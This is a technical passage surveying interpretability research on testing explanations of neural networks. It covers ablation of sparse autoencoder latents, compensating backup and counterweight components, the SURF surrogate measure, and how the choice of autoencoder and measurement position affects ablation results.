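The check with zeroed channels also has weaknesses. On a vision transformer, Zhang and McMillan masked patches of the picture's representation instead of channels. The surviving share was 0.453 for the optimised masks and 0.467 for AttnLRP, so the test didn't separate them. The replacement value also mattered. When they replaced each channel with its mean instead of zero, some shares rose above 1, which they found hard to interpret.

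### Taking replacement values from an altered picture

Experimenters can also combine the two tests by taking the replacement values for a latent ablation from a run on an altered input. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) does this to find circuits in vision transformers. The experimenters take a picture of, say, a zebra and use a generative model to paint over the animal in a copy. They run the network on both pictures, and in the run on the original they replace the contributions of connections outside the proposed circuit with those from the altered picture. If the classifier still recognises the zebra, the circuit is enough to carry the evidence that the alteration removed.

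The same swap would show that the explanation of the zebra score at the start of this section is mistaken. The experimenter deletes the stripes, records latent A's value, and puts that value into the run on the original picture. The grass is still there, so latent A has the same value as before and the score stays at 7. Doing the same with latent B lowers the score to 3. The swap measures how much of the stripes' effect passes through each latent, which neither deletion nor zeroing can measure alone.

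Like input deletion, the swap depends on the fill. If the generative model paints some stripes back in, latent B will keep part of its value and seem less important than it is. The swap also can't detect a latent that responds to something present in both versions. Latent A, which responds to the grass, contributes 3 of the 7 points, but removing only the stripes would show that it contributes nothing to their effect. An experimenter would need to paint over the grass to measure A's contribution.

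## Does a change in the output show that the explanation is faithful?

Suppose an experimenter zeroes a latent labeled "stripes", and a classifier's score for "zebra" falls. A reader could take this result as support for any of four claims.

| Claim | How to test it | What zeroing the latent shows |
|---|---|---|
| Effect: removing the latent changes the output | Remove the latent and record the output | Supports the claim, for that input and replacement value |
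| Necessity: the output needs the latent | Remove the latent and check whether the output disappears | Supports the claim only if the output disappears, and only for that input and replacement value |
| Sufficiency: the latent is enough for the output | Remove everything else and check whether the output survives | Nothing |
| Label: the latent responds to stripes | Change the stripes in the picture and record the latent's activation | Nothing |

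The safest claim is that the latent affects the output, because the runs with and without ablation differ only in that latent, though part of the effect may come from the replacement value. The claim that the latent is necessary is stronger. If ablation lowers the zebra score from 7 to 4 and "zebra" is still the top class, the score depends on the latent, but the latent isn't necessary for the decision. Inserting the latent tests whether it is sufficient.

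Removing a latent from the network does not test whether its label is correct, as the CLIP feature "Despair" illustrated. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and grades the kinds of evidence they offer. It rates the support for a label as weak if the label rests on a few selected examples, moderate if the label predicts the latent's activation on new positive and negative examples, and stronger if the label also separates the latent from others that respond to similar things. A good prediction score can still mislead. In a comparison cited in the review, automatic labels scored about as well, in several settings, on networks with random weights as on trained ones.

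### Redundant latents

Ablation can also miss a latent that matters. For example, if a network outputs max(a, b) and the latents a and b are both 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Each latent is sufficient for the output, but neither is necessary. If the network output min(a, b) instead, removing either latent would reduce the output to 0, so both would be necessary and neither would be sufficient on its own.

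If there is a third latent, c, that has no effect on max(a, b), removing one latent at a time gives all three a score of zero. The scores therefore don't distinguish a and b, which produce the output, from c, which does nothing. Removing the latents in sequence is more informative. An explanation that ranks a and b above c gives outputs of 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an AUC of 0.50, while one that puts c anywhere else gives 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an AUC of 0.83. But this requires an explanation that already names both a and b. An explanation that names only a is incomplete, but a test that removes only a makes it look entirely false.

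### Later layers that compensate

Language models show something similar. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer caused another layer to change its behaviour and make up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so training with random removals can't be the only cause. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect in several model families when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text. The compensation was generally incomplete, but it varied a great deal between prompts and on some it more than made up for the loss.

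Rushing and Nanda identify two mechanisms that can compensate for removing a head. One is the final normalisation, which rescales the model's last vector to a standard size before the model computes its word scores. If removing a head makes that vector shorter, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including other evidence for the same word. The other is a small set of neurons in late layers that normally counteract the head's contribution and do so less once the head is gone.

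The effect can be large. In the Mary and John task, three attention heads in GPT-2 help write the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three, and the model's preference for the correct name changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing them together with eight backup heads that earlier researchers had identified did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

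Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can be impossible to detect in the intact network. A dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when removed alone. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each component's effect with and without the main heads, and rank components by how much the effect grows when those heads are removed. In the max(a, b) example, removing b has no effect while a is present but an effect of 1 after a is gone, whereas removing latent c has no effect either way.

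In GPT-2, this ranking identified the eight backups among 141 candidate heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score computed from the intact network. To check whether damage in general could explain the result, Gong and colleagues sampled 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth and in how much their removal harmed the task and moved the output. Removing each of these sets instead of the main heads gave an average AUROC of 0.40, below chance. The method's main limitation is that the experimenter has to know the main components beforehand.

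The same concern about damage applies to image models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block of a vision network with applying disturbances of the same size, at the same place, that are unrelated to what the block computed. The network's compensation depended on what the block computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

### Backups or counterweights

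Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some later components oppose the ablated component all along, and that removing it merely stops this opposition. They dispute that anything switches on to repair the damage. Suppose one component adds 4 to the output and a later one subtracts half of whatever the first adds. Removing the first component takes away its 4, but the later one also stops subtracting 2, so the output falls by only 2. The later component seems to have repaired half of the damage, although it follows the same rule as before.

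A small drop in output can therefore reflect either a counterweight or a backup. With a counterweight, the drop of 2 is the component's true net effect in the intact network, and it understates only the direct contribution of 4. With a backup, such as b in max(a, b), ablating a may not change the output at all, even though a is enough to produce it by itself.

To separate the two accounts, Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether factual statements were true. Every statement had a false twin that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the answer. They set the core to values between the one it takes on the true statement and the one it takes on the false statement, and measured how much each later component contributed to the answer. A backup that switches on should show no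 change at first and then a rise. A counterweight should follow a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ.

Here λ is 1 when the core has its normal value, −1 when it has its value on the twin, and 0 halfway between these values. The term "own" doesn't depend on the core, and γ is negative for a counterweight.

Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings of the core also predicted the contributions at two settings in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This supports the idea that the opposition exists before ablation. But they chose components whose weights link them to words for truth and falsity, and they studied one task at one word position. They also note that the test shows a smooth response but can't rule out smooth curves other than a straight line.

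They also examined the Mary and John task, where seven of the ten heads they could reach followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. Gong and colleagues had found that after they removed the main heads, holding the backup heads at their original outputs sharply reduced the preference for the right name. That result fits either account, because a counterweight held at its usual value would keep subtracting 2 after the component was gone, so the output would fall by 4 instead of 2.

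The variable λ also shows that zeroing a neuron can send a strong signal instead of removing information. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false statement. The neutral value is the midpoint, 4. The false statement's activation is 1 below the midpoint and zero is 4 below it, so zeroing the neuron on the true statement sets λ to −4. The later layers then receive a signal for "false" four times as strong as the one the false statement produces. Replacing the activation with its mean avoids this only on average, because different pairs of statements have different midpoints.

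### An intervention that succeeds by an unused route

Even a large and specific effect can give the wrong idea of how a network works. Lamsiyah and colleagues show this with a three-coordinate layer in a network whose output is the sum of coordinates 2 and 3. The activations are (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B. Coordinate 1 distinguishes the inputs, but the later layers don't use it. Coordinate 2 would change the output if it were active, but it is zero on both inputs. Coordinate 3 alone produces the difference in output.

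An experimenter proposes that the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries the information. To test this, he replaces the component of B's activations along v with A's. A's component is √2 and B's is 0, so the replacement adds √2 · v = (1, 1, 0) to B's activations.

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B with A's value along v | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
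| A with v projected out | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The third row shows the survey's result. B now gives exactly A's output, although coordinate 3, which normally produces that output, hasn't changed. The intervention read the difference between the inputs from a coordinate that doesn't affect the output and wrote it to one that the network doesn't normally use.

The last row extends the example to ablation. Projecting v out of A lowers the output from 1 to 0, so in a deletion test, the whole output would appear to depend on v. A better replacement value doesn't help, because A and B end up with the same output whatever constant replaces the part along v, just as they do when a constant replaces coordinate 3. With squared error as the loss, the optimal ablation gap is 0.25 for both v and coordinate 3.

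Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that testing the coordinates separately exposes the mistake. On input A, zeroing coordinate 1 or coordinate 2 leaves the output unchanged, while zeroing coordinate 3 lowers it to 0. The edited activations also call for caution, because coordinate 2 takes values of 1 and −1 that it never has on the real inputs.

The example simplifies an argument that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024 about interventions on directions in language models. Lamsiyah and colleagues offer it as an illustration and don't claim that every trained SAE behaves this way. Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers dispute how far the original argument applies. The example still shows that a successful intervention doesn't prove a mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore rate a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence for a latent's role. For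 stronger evidence, they ask for controls for reconstruction error, tests of alternative routes, and changes to the meaning of the input.

### The causal argument

The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains such gaps with a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. The lowest rung is about association, such as whether a latent tends to be active when the model refuses a request. The middle rung is about intervention, such as whether changing the latent changes how often the model refuses. The top rung is about counterfactuals, such as whether changing the latent would have made the model refuse a particular request that it answered.

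Ablation is an intervention, the middle rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. If removing a set of components changes the output on average over some prompts, the experimenter has learned only the average effect of that removal on those prompts. Researchers often call the set "the mechanism", which also implies that the output needs the set and that no other set could do the same job. An average can't establish that the output needs the set, because necessity concerns particular inputs. To show that the set is unique, the experimenter has to rule out the alternatives.

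A trained network is a known calculation, so an experimenter can run the same input with and without a latent and see what the output would have been without it. Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims unverifiable without further assumptions, which seems too strict for this simple case, and they allow a claim of this kind about a single run in their own example. Claims about concepts are harder to verify. Two runs can show what happens without latent 274, but they show what would have happened without "dog" only if the latent and the concept coincide.

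What an experimenter can learn also depends on how they can interact with the system. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, measuring the components of an intact GPT-2 one at a time does not reliably reveal its dormant backups, but removing the main heads reveals them.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models to see how often researchers claim too much. Roughly half the claims used wording that readers could take as stronger than the evidence. This is a pilot study, and the count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues therefore present the result as a problem of vocabulary and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

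### Is deletion unreliable in principle?

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion as a measure of faithfulness, whether the experimenter deletes pixels, weights or concepts. Their first reason is that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. The replacement value has to remove all of the concept without changing any other concept, and neither zero nor any other common value is certain to do so. Their second reason is that averaging over all the values the concept could have taken would be more accurate, but requires too much computation when there are many dimensions.

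Their other reason is the off-distribution objection, which they extend from pixels to weights and concepts. They cite a 2020 study in which Slack and colleagues changed how a model behaved on unrealistic inputs, so that explanations based on such inputs hid the model's reliance on an undesirable feature. Someone who wanted to hide what a model relies on could do the same.

Both reasons are valid warnings, but Kumar and Ahuja take their evidence from research on deleting parts of the input and don't measure how serious the problems are for latents. Optimal ablation reduces the harm from a badly chosen constant, and in the collage experiment removing a latent kept embeddings closer to real ones than any pixel fill did, but neither result provides the guarantee Kumar and Ahuja ask for.

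Their objection about the distribution is also weakest in the setting they study, the final linear layer of a classifier. Because the layer is linear, the exact formula given earlier for the drop in score holds whether or not the edited activation resembles a real one. The objection about clean deletion still applies, because concept directions can overlap. If v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.8, 0.6), projecting v₁ out of an activation also removes most of what lies along v₂.

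### SURF

In place of deletion, Kumar and Ahuja propose a measure called Surrogate Faithfulness, or SURF. It leaves the network alone and checks whether a simple calculation on the explanation reproduces the network's output. The surrogate for class i is

ŷᵢ = αᵢ₁aᵢ₁ + αᵢ₂aᵢ₂ + … + αᵢₖaᵢₖ,

where the a's are the activations of the concepts that the explanation gives for the class, and each α is the importance that it assigns to one of them.

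This form resembles the final layer of a classifier. If a class has the weights (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), its score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, plus a constant. The weights have length 5 and point in the direction (0.6, 0.8), along which h extends 2 units. An explanation that names this direction as its only concept and gives it an importance of 5 therefore predicts 2 × 5 = 10, which is exactly the score without the constant.

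Kumar and Ahuja give three reasons for this design. First, a person reading an explanation has to work out the output from the concepts, so a complicated surrogate would credit the explanation for inference that the reader has to do. Second, the surrogate should use the importances, because otherwise wrong importances would not worsen the score. Third, the errors should cover all the classes, because an explanation may get the winning class right and the rest wrong.

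SURF reports two errors. The logit error is the average of |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| over all classes and inputs. For the probability error, the experimenter turns both sets of scores into probabilities, adds up the absolute differences and halves the sum, which gives a value between 0 and 1. If the real probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the error is 0.1 even though the surrogate gets the top class right.

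### The check with random explanations

Since nobody knows the correct score for an ordinary explanation, Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF on explanations they could already rank from best to worst. They used a ResNet-50 fine-tuned to recognise 101 kinds of object. The best explanation consisted of the classifier's own final weights. They then replaced the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1, and after that replaced the concept vectors too. A good measure should give a worse score at each step.

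SURF was compared with two earlier surrogates. The ICE surrogate rebuilds h from the concepts and passes it to the real final layer. The ConceptSHAP surrogate does the same but trains a small network to rebuild h. Each number is the probability error, averaged over ten runs.

| Surrogate | Classifier's own weights | Random importances | Random importances and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
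| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

Only SURF behaves as it should. The ICE surrogate doesn't use the importances, so random importances don't affect it. The ConceptSHAP surrogate scores random vectors much better than the classifier's own weights, which shows that a trained surrogate can be far from measuring the explanation.

Passing this check is less impressive than it sounds, because with the classifier's own weights the SURF surrogate is the final layer, so its error must be zero. With random importances, the surrogate still chose the same top class as the classifier on 97.5% of the pictures, but its probability error was almost as large as that of a completely random explanation. The difference in scale is probably the reason. If the real importances are well above 1, replacing them with numbers below 1 shrinks every score and makes the probabilities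 nearly equal. For example, scores of 6 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.998, but scores of 0.6 and 0 give it 0.65. The logit error separated the two explanations better, at 2.70 and 3.17.

Kumar and Ahuja didn't apply the same check to deletion tests, because they had already rejected those tests. The comparison therefore can't show that SURF is better than deletion. The check would need some adjustment for deletion, because they gave each class a single concept, which leaves nothing to rank. Deletion would probably pass the adjusted check. In the studies described earlier, random rankings of CLIP's latents did much worse than attribution scores, and subtracting random vectors from a sentiment classifier changed almost no labels.

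### Which explanations does SURF favour?

Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven methods, allowing each about five concepts per class. The results below are for the same ResNet-50. The last column shows how often the surrogate and the classifier agreed on the top class.

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
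| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

MCD and HU-MCD let a concept span several directions instead of one. The SAE had the lowest errors here and on two other classifiers, VGG11 and InceptionV3. On a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the SAE's surrogate was off by 3.67 years on average and CDISCO's by 32.6. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful.

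That verdict depends on what the methods are meant to explain. Most of them find the concepts for a class using only pictures of that class. SURF then uses the concepts for "train" to predict the train score on pictures of everything else. Kumar and Ahuja themselves expect the concepts to do badly there. A method meant to explain only why pictures of trains get the label "train" may fail this test even if its explanation is correct for those pictures. Deletion curves usually test this narrower kind of explanation, because the experimenter removes the concepts for "train" from pictures that the classifier labels as trains.

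Another problem is that CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, the shares of variation described earlier, but SURF multiplies each concept's activation by its index as if the index were a weight in the final layer. Since the indices lie between 0 and 1, they probably shrink the scores as the random importances did. That would explain how CRAFT can agree with the classifier on 90.6% of top classes and still have a probability error of 0.878. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja computed the importances from the classifier's own weights, which are on the right scale. They could reply that an explanation should give people numbers from which they can work out the output. Even so, CRAFT's probability error combines errors about the network with a difference in units.

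One comparison shows that the two kinds of test can disagree. The paper that introduced HU-MCD reported, based on a deletion test, that it was more faithful than MCD. With SURF, HU-MCD scored higher when the explanations contained few concepts, but MCD overtook it as the number of concepts grew. The comparison doesn't establish which test is right.

### A matching output with the wrong mechanism

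Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that SURF works only on the final layer, because the nonlinear steps after an earlier layer would make a linear surrogate inadequate. The final layer is the part of the network that least needs explaining, since anyone can read its weights. Most studies of SAE features in language models ablate latents in earlier layers, where Kumar and Ahuja's worry about the distribution is more serious and SURF is not available as an alternative.

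A surrogate can also reproduce the output using something the network doesn't use. In the network with three coordinates, half of coordinate 1 equals the output on both inputs, so an explanation that names coordinate 1 would score perfectly when tested with a linear surrogate. Ablation reveals the mistake, because removing coordinate 1 doesn't change the network's output.

| Explanation names | Surrogate's error on A and B | Drop in A's output after removal |
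|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Direction v | 0 | 1 |
| Coordinate 3 | 0 | 1 |

The direction v passes both tests. To reject it, the experimenter needs another input, C, with activations of (2, 0, 0) and an output of 0. The surrogates based on coordinate 1 and on v both predict 1 for this input, while the one based on coordinate 3 correctly predicts 0. Joshi and colleagues point out that if, for example, sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can tell which of them a latent represents. An input like C is easy to write down for three coordinates, but in a real network the experimenter has to find pictures or sentences for which the competing explanations disagree, and the dataset may not contain any.

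## How much does the score depend on the dictionary and on where it is measured?

Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model can give different ablation results because they divide up the activations differently. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on identical data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features.

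Suppose a concept adds 4 to a model's output. One SAE represents it with a single latent. A second SAE splits it between two latents that contribute 2 each. A third captures 3 in one latent and leaves the other 1 in its reconstruction error. If the experimenter removes each SAE's top latent and leaves the error in place, the output falls by 4, 2 and 3 respectively. All three measurements are correct, but they depend on the dictionary as well as on the model.

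SAEs can also differ in which words activate a latent, and this affects where experimenters test it.

### Testing latents where they are most active

A latent may be active at many positions in a collection of texts, and removing it can have a different effect at each one. Experimenters usually measure the effect where the latent is most active. The activations come from the SAE, so the choice of SAE determines which positions they test.

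In an invented example, two SAEs each have a latent for capital cities. In both SAEs, removing the latent changes the output by 4 at the word "Paris" and by 1 at the word "Rome". But the latent is most active at "Paris" in the first SAE and at "Rome" in the second. An experimenter who tests each latent where it is most active gets 4 for the first and 1 for the second, and may wrongly conclude that the latent matters more in the first SAE, when the scores differ only because they were measured at different words.

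Noël measured how often this happens, using six SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and six on a middle layer of Gemma-3-1B. The six SAEs for each model started from the same random weights, so each latent began as the same direction in all six. One was the standard version, and the other five each differed from it in one way. Two kept their decoder directions close to the starting values, one learned more slowly, one allowed 41 active latents at a time instead of 82, and one saw the training text in a different order. Noël ablated each latent at one position at a time and measured the effect by KL divergence.

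Each SAE selected up to six positions per latent. Noël compared the selections using the Jaccard index, which is the number of positions in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of six have an index of 0.09 if they share one position and 0.2 if they share two. The average was 0.141 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.121 on Gemma-3-1B, so two SAEs typically shared only one or two of the six positions.

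The SAEs had the same top position for 13.9% of latents on Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% on Gemma-3-1B. The Gemma-2-2B figure is about four times the 3.5% expected from choosing at random among the positions where each latent was active. For most latents, though, an experimenter would still examine a different word depending on which SAE they used.

Using more text increased the disagreement, because there were more positions to choose from. When Noël increased the collection from 96 sequences to 384 and then 1,536, agreement on the top position fell from 18.1% to 13.9% and then 10.0% on Gemma-2-2B, and from 13.6% to 11.3% and then 9.4% on Gemma-3-1B.

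### The shared-position design

Noël measured all six SAEs at the same positions to separate the effect of the SAE from the effect of the position. For each latent, Noël considered only positions where it was active in every SAE, and ranked them by the latent's lowest activation across the six so that no single SAE determined the choice.

The analysis then split the variation in ablation effects into parts. Some latents have larger effects in every SAE, and some SAEs give larger effects for every latent. The interaction between the two matters most here because it measures how much a latent's importance depends on the SAE. In the capital cities example, the difference between 4 and 1 could appear as interaction, even though it comes entirely from the words.

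Noël also computed a reliability coefficient from these parts,

reliability = V(latent) / (V(latent) + V(interaction) + V(rest)/n),

where each V is a variance and n is the number of SAEs. It estimates the squared correlation between effects measured with one set of SAEs and effects measured with another.

| Model | Who chooses the positions | Interaction, share of variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
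| Gemma-2-2B | Each SAE | 7.6% | 0.738 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Shared by all six | 0.0% | 0.869 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Each SAE | 11.9% | 0.634 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Shared by all six | 2.4% | 0.767 |

Both rows for a model use the same latents, 93 for Gemma-2-2B and 53 for Gemma-3-1B. Sharing the positions removed most of the interaction. The estimate of 0.0% means only that Noël couldn't distinguish the interaction from zero. Noël points out that the higher reliability isn't separate evidence, because the interaction is in the denominator of the reliability formula.

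An earlier version of the paper measured each SAE only at its own positions and concluded that causal importance is not a property of the latent. Noël withdrew this conclusion because the shared design showed that much of the apparent disagreement came from the choice of positions.

Even with the new result, one number may not be enough to describe a latent's importance. In the original design, differences between positions for the same latent in the same SAE made up 67.4% of the variance. The position in the text, the strength of the activation and its rank together explained only 0.5% of these differences. Noël suggests that researchers may need to report a distribution of effects over words instead of a single value.

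### How far the result extends

The rule for choosing shared positions could have exaggerated the improvement, because it favours words where the latent is active in all six SAEs. Noël therefore tried a second rule, which started from every SAE's own top positions and kept those where the latent was active in all six. The interaction was again 0.0% on Gemma-2-2B, but on Gemma-3-1B it was 6.3%, compared with 2.4% under the first rule. About half of the improvement on Gemma-3-1B depended on the rule.

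The shared design also excludes latents that the SAEs rarely activate at the same words. Only 55% of the latents on Gemma-2-2B and 35% on Gemma-3-1B had a usable shared position. Noël argues that this makes the estimated effect of position too small, since position matters most for the excluded latents. But where a latent is active is part of what an SAE has learned, so two SAEs that activate "the same" latent at different words may have learned different features. A test restricted to the words they share can't detect this.

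Such differences can arise even when training starts from the same weights. In the SAE whose decoder could change freely, the typical latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.231 with its starting direction after training. All six SAEs were also trained on just 12 million words or word pieces, whereas Google trained its Gemma Scope SAEs on billions.

Noël checked the disagreement about positions on six of these released SAEs. Because these SAEs don't share a starting point, Noël matched the latents whose decoder directions were most similar. Across the 15 pairs of SAEs, matched latents had the same top position 30% to 48% of the time. In two pairs that Noël examined more closely, the figures were 60.2% and 52.3% even for latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. So the problem also affects SAEs that researchers use. But agreement was two to three times higher than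 among the SAEs that Noël trained, which suggests that their short training may have exaggerated the problem. The shared-position remedy hasn't been tested on released SAEs because the analysis requires a common starting point.

### The size of what is removed

Dictionaries also differ in the length of the vector that an ablation subtracts. In Noël's data, the typical length rose from 3.60 for the least frequently active tenth of latents to 14.76 for the most frequently active tenth. A larger effect may therefore mean only that the ablation subtracted a longer vector.

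Noël compared the rarest latents in a trained SAE with latents of similar frequency in an untrained one. Removing a trained latent had about 0.68 times the effect of removing an untrained one when measured by raw KL divergence, but about 1.69 times the effect when the divergence was divided by the length of the vector removed. Both differences were statistically significant, so the same 75 latents gave opposite conclusions. Both measures are valid. The raw effect measures how much the model depended on the latent's whole contribution, while the scaled effect measures how sensitive the model was to each unit of that contribution.

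The number of active latents also matters. Noël compared the effects in the four SAEs with free decoders to those in the two whose decoders stayed near their starting values. The ratio ranged from 1.007 to 2.297. The largest values came from the SAE that allowed only 41 active latents, and without it the highest ratio was 1.623. With half as many latents to represent the same activation, each one carries more of it, so removing one has a larger effect.

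Noël also surveyed five papers that measure the effect of removing individual latents and concluded that only one, which used a hand-picked word, properly reports the position. The survey seems to be wrong about at least one of the others. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) state in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* that they average over every position where the latent is active. This avoids relying on a single peak, though the SAE still determines which positions enter the average.

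### Single-token features in three families of SAEs

Cho and colleagues studied latents that respond to one word, such as "Paris". These latents are convenient for comparing SAEs because the experimenter knows which word's score should fall when the latent is removed. The team surveyed 3.9 million latents in six language models and, for the ablation tests, selected latents whose decoder direction was much closer to one word's vector in the model than to any other word's.

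They removed each single-token latent wherever it was active in 4,096 short texts and recorded the change in the logit of its word. As controls, they removed randomly chosen latents with similar activations from the same SAE. In 178 of 208 layers, removing the single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls.

The SAEs are grouped into families by how they were trained. Gemma Scope gives every latent its own activation threshold, a design called JumpReLU. BatchTopK keeps the strongest activations across a batch of texts. Llama Scope keeps a fixed number of latents during training and is then converted to thresholds. The table's fourth column counts the layers where ablation also significantly changed the word predicted from a later layer. The last column gives the share of latents whose removal at most doubled the word's rank, as read from the same layer.

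| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Layers that affect a later layer | Rank nearly unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68.4% |
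| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 95.5% |

Cho and colleagues conclude that Llama Scope latents are redundant, because other latents make up for their removal. Removing a latent that contributes very little would also leave the word's rank nearly unchanged, so the last column alone is not enough to establish redundancy.

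They also describe the contrast as one between SAE families on the same base model. But in these results they tested Llama Scope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1, and they tested neither of the other families on those models, so the contrast could come from the models as easily as from the SAEs.

The comparison on Gemma-3-1B is better evidence, because the model is the same. Replacing Gemma Scope with BatchTopK raised the number of layers with a significant drop from 9 to 18 and lowered the share of nearly unchanged ranks from 90.8% to 68.4%. On Gemma-2-2B, the two SAE families gave similar results, so the effect of switching SAEs can vary considerably between models.

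To find the cause, Cho and colleagues compared 627 pairs of latents matched by word. Removing the BatchTopK latent had a larger effect on later layers than removing the Gemma Scope one. To isolate the activation function, they also compared 142 latents from SAEs of the same width at one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The JumpReLU latents had larger effects on the word's rank than latents from an SAE that kept a fixed number active. Because the two results conflict, Cho and colleagues suspect other parts of the training, such as the data and the size of the dictionary. The second comparison covers only one layer and was only just significant (p = 0.036), so it doesn't rule out the activation function as a partial cause.

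The depth of the layer also affected the score. With Gemma Scope on Gemma-2-2B, removing a latent lowered its word's logit by 0.020 on average in the first quarter of the layers and by 0.262 in the last quarter. But the disruption to the layers between the latent and the output was about seven times larger for early latents. An experimenter who records only the final logit would rate the early latents as unimportant, although removing them changes much of the later computation.

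### Ablation specificity

A large effect on the expected output is weak evidence if every other output changes as well. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measures this with ablation specificity, which divides the effect on the target by the effect on everything else:

specificity = average drop in the target output / average absolute change in the other outputs.

If removing a latent lowers the target by 0.5 and changes the others by 0.01 on average, the specificity is 50. A value near 1 means the target changed about as much as the others did on average.

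Bal applied it to a tiny network whose features were known in advance. The network compresses 32 input features into 8 dimensions and then reconstructs them, representing 22 of them well. Bal trained two SAEs on the compressed activations, one allowing 4 active latents at a time and the other 13. Bal paired each of the 22 features with the latent whose decoder direction had the highest cosine with it, ignoring the sign. For each pair, Bal then presented inputs containing only that feature and zeroed the latent.

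For the SAE with 4 active latents, the median specificity was 168.8. For the one with 13, it was exactly zero, because 17 of the 22 matched latents were never active when their feature was present. Only one of those 17 pairs had passed the standard similarity test, a cosine of at least 0.90. The paper's abstract says that up to 77% of the features that passed were inactive in this way, but 77% is 17 out of all 22 pairs, including those that failed the test.

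Bal later repeated the experiment with stricter control over the order of calculations. The better SAE gave a similar result to before, with all 22 features passing the cosine test and two of them having inactive latents. In the worse SAE, 18 features now passed, and three of these (17%) had inactive latents. Bal attributes the change to small numerical differences during training. But only about 11% of features had passed with this setting in the original experiments, with little variation across three training runs, so a jump to 18 out of 22 seems too large to be explained by rounding alone.

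The inactive latents in the better SAE come from features that the network stored as opposites along one direction. Features 1 and 8 had a cosine of −0.9998, and the SAE learned a single latent for their shared direction. SAE latents can't be negative, so this one was active whenever feature 1 was present, with a specificity of 535, and never when feature 8 was present. Because the matching ignored signs, it assigned the latent to both features. Keeping the sign would have avoided this mistake without any ablation.

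These cases also show that zeroing tests only one way a latent can matter. When Bal set the same latent to a negative value, the output for feature 8 rose with a specificity of 310. The latent's direction could therefore control feature 8, even though zeroing the latent had no effect on that feature.

Bal then tested a published SAE for GPT-2 on 83 concepts, such as astronomy and beekeeping, using eight sentences about each concept and eight without it. The target output was the average logit of words related to the concept. Only seven concepts had a matching latent, even with the required cosine lowered to 0.5, and one of the seven latents was never active on its concept's sentences. The median specificity was 1.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 5.34. Removing a matched latent therefore affected words related to its own concept hardly more than words related to other concepts.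 The result may reflect poor matching more than a poor SAE, because the test covered only seven latents from one layer and the directions were estimated from eight sentences.

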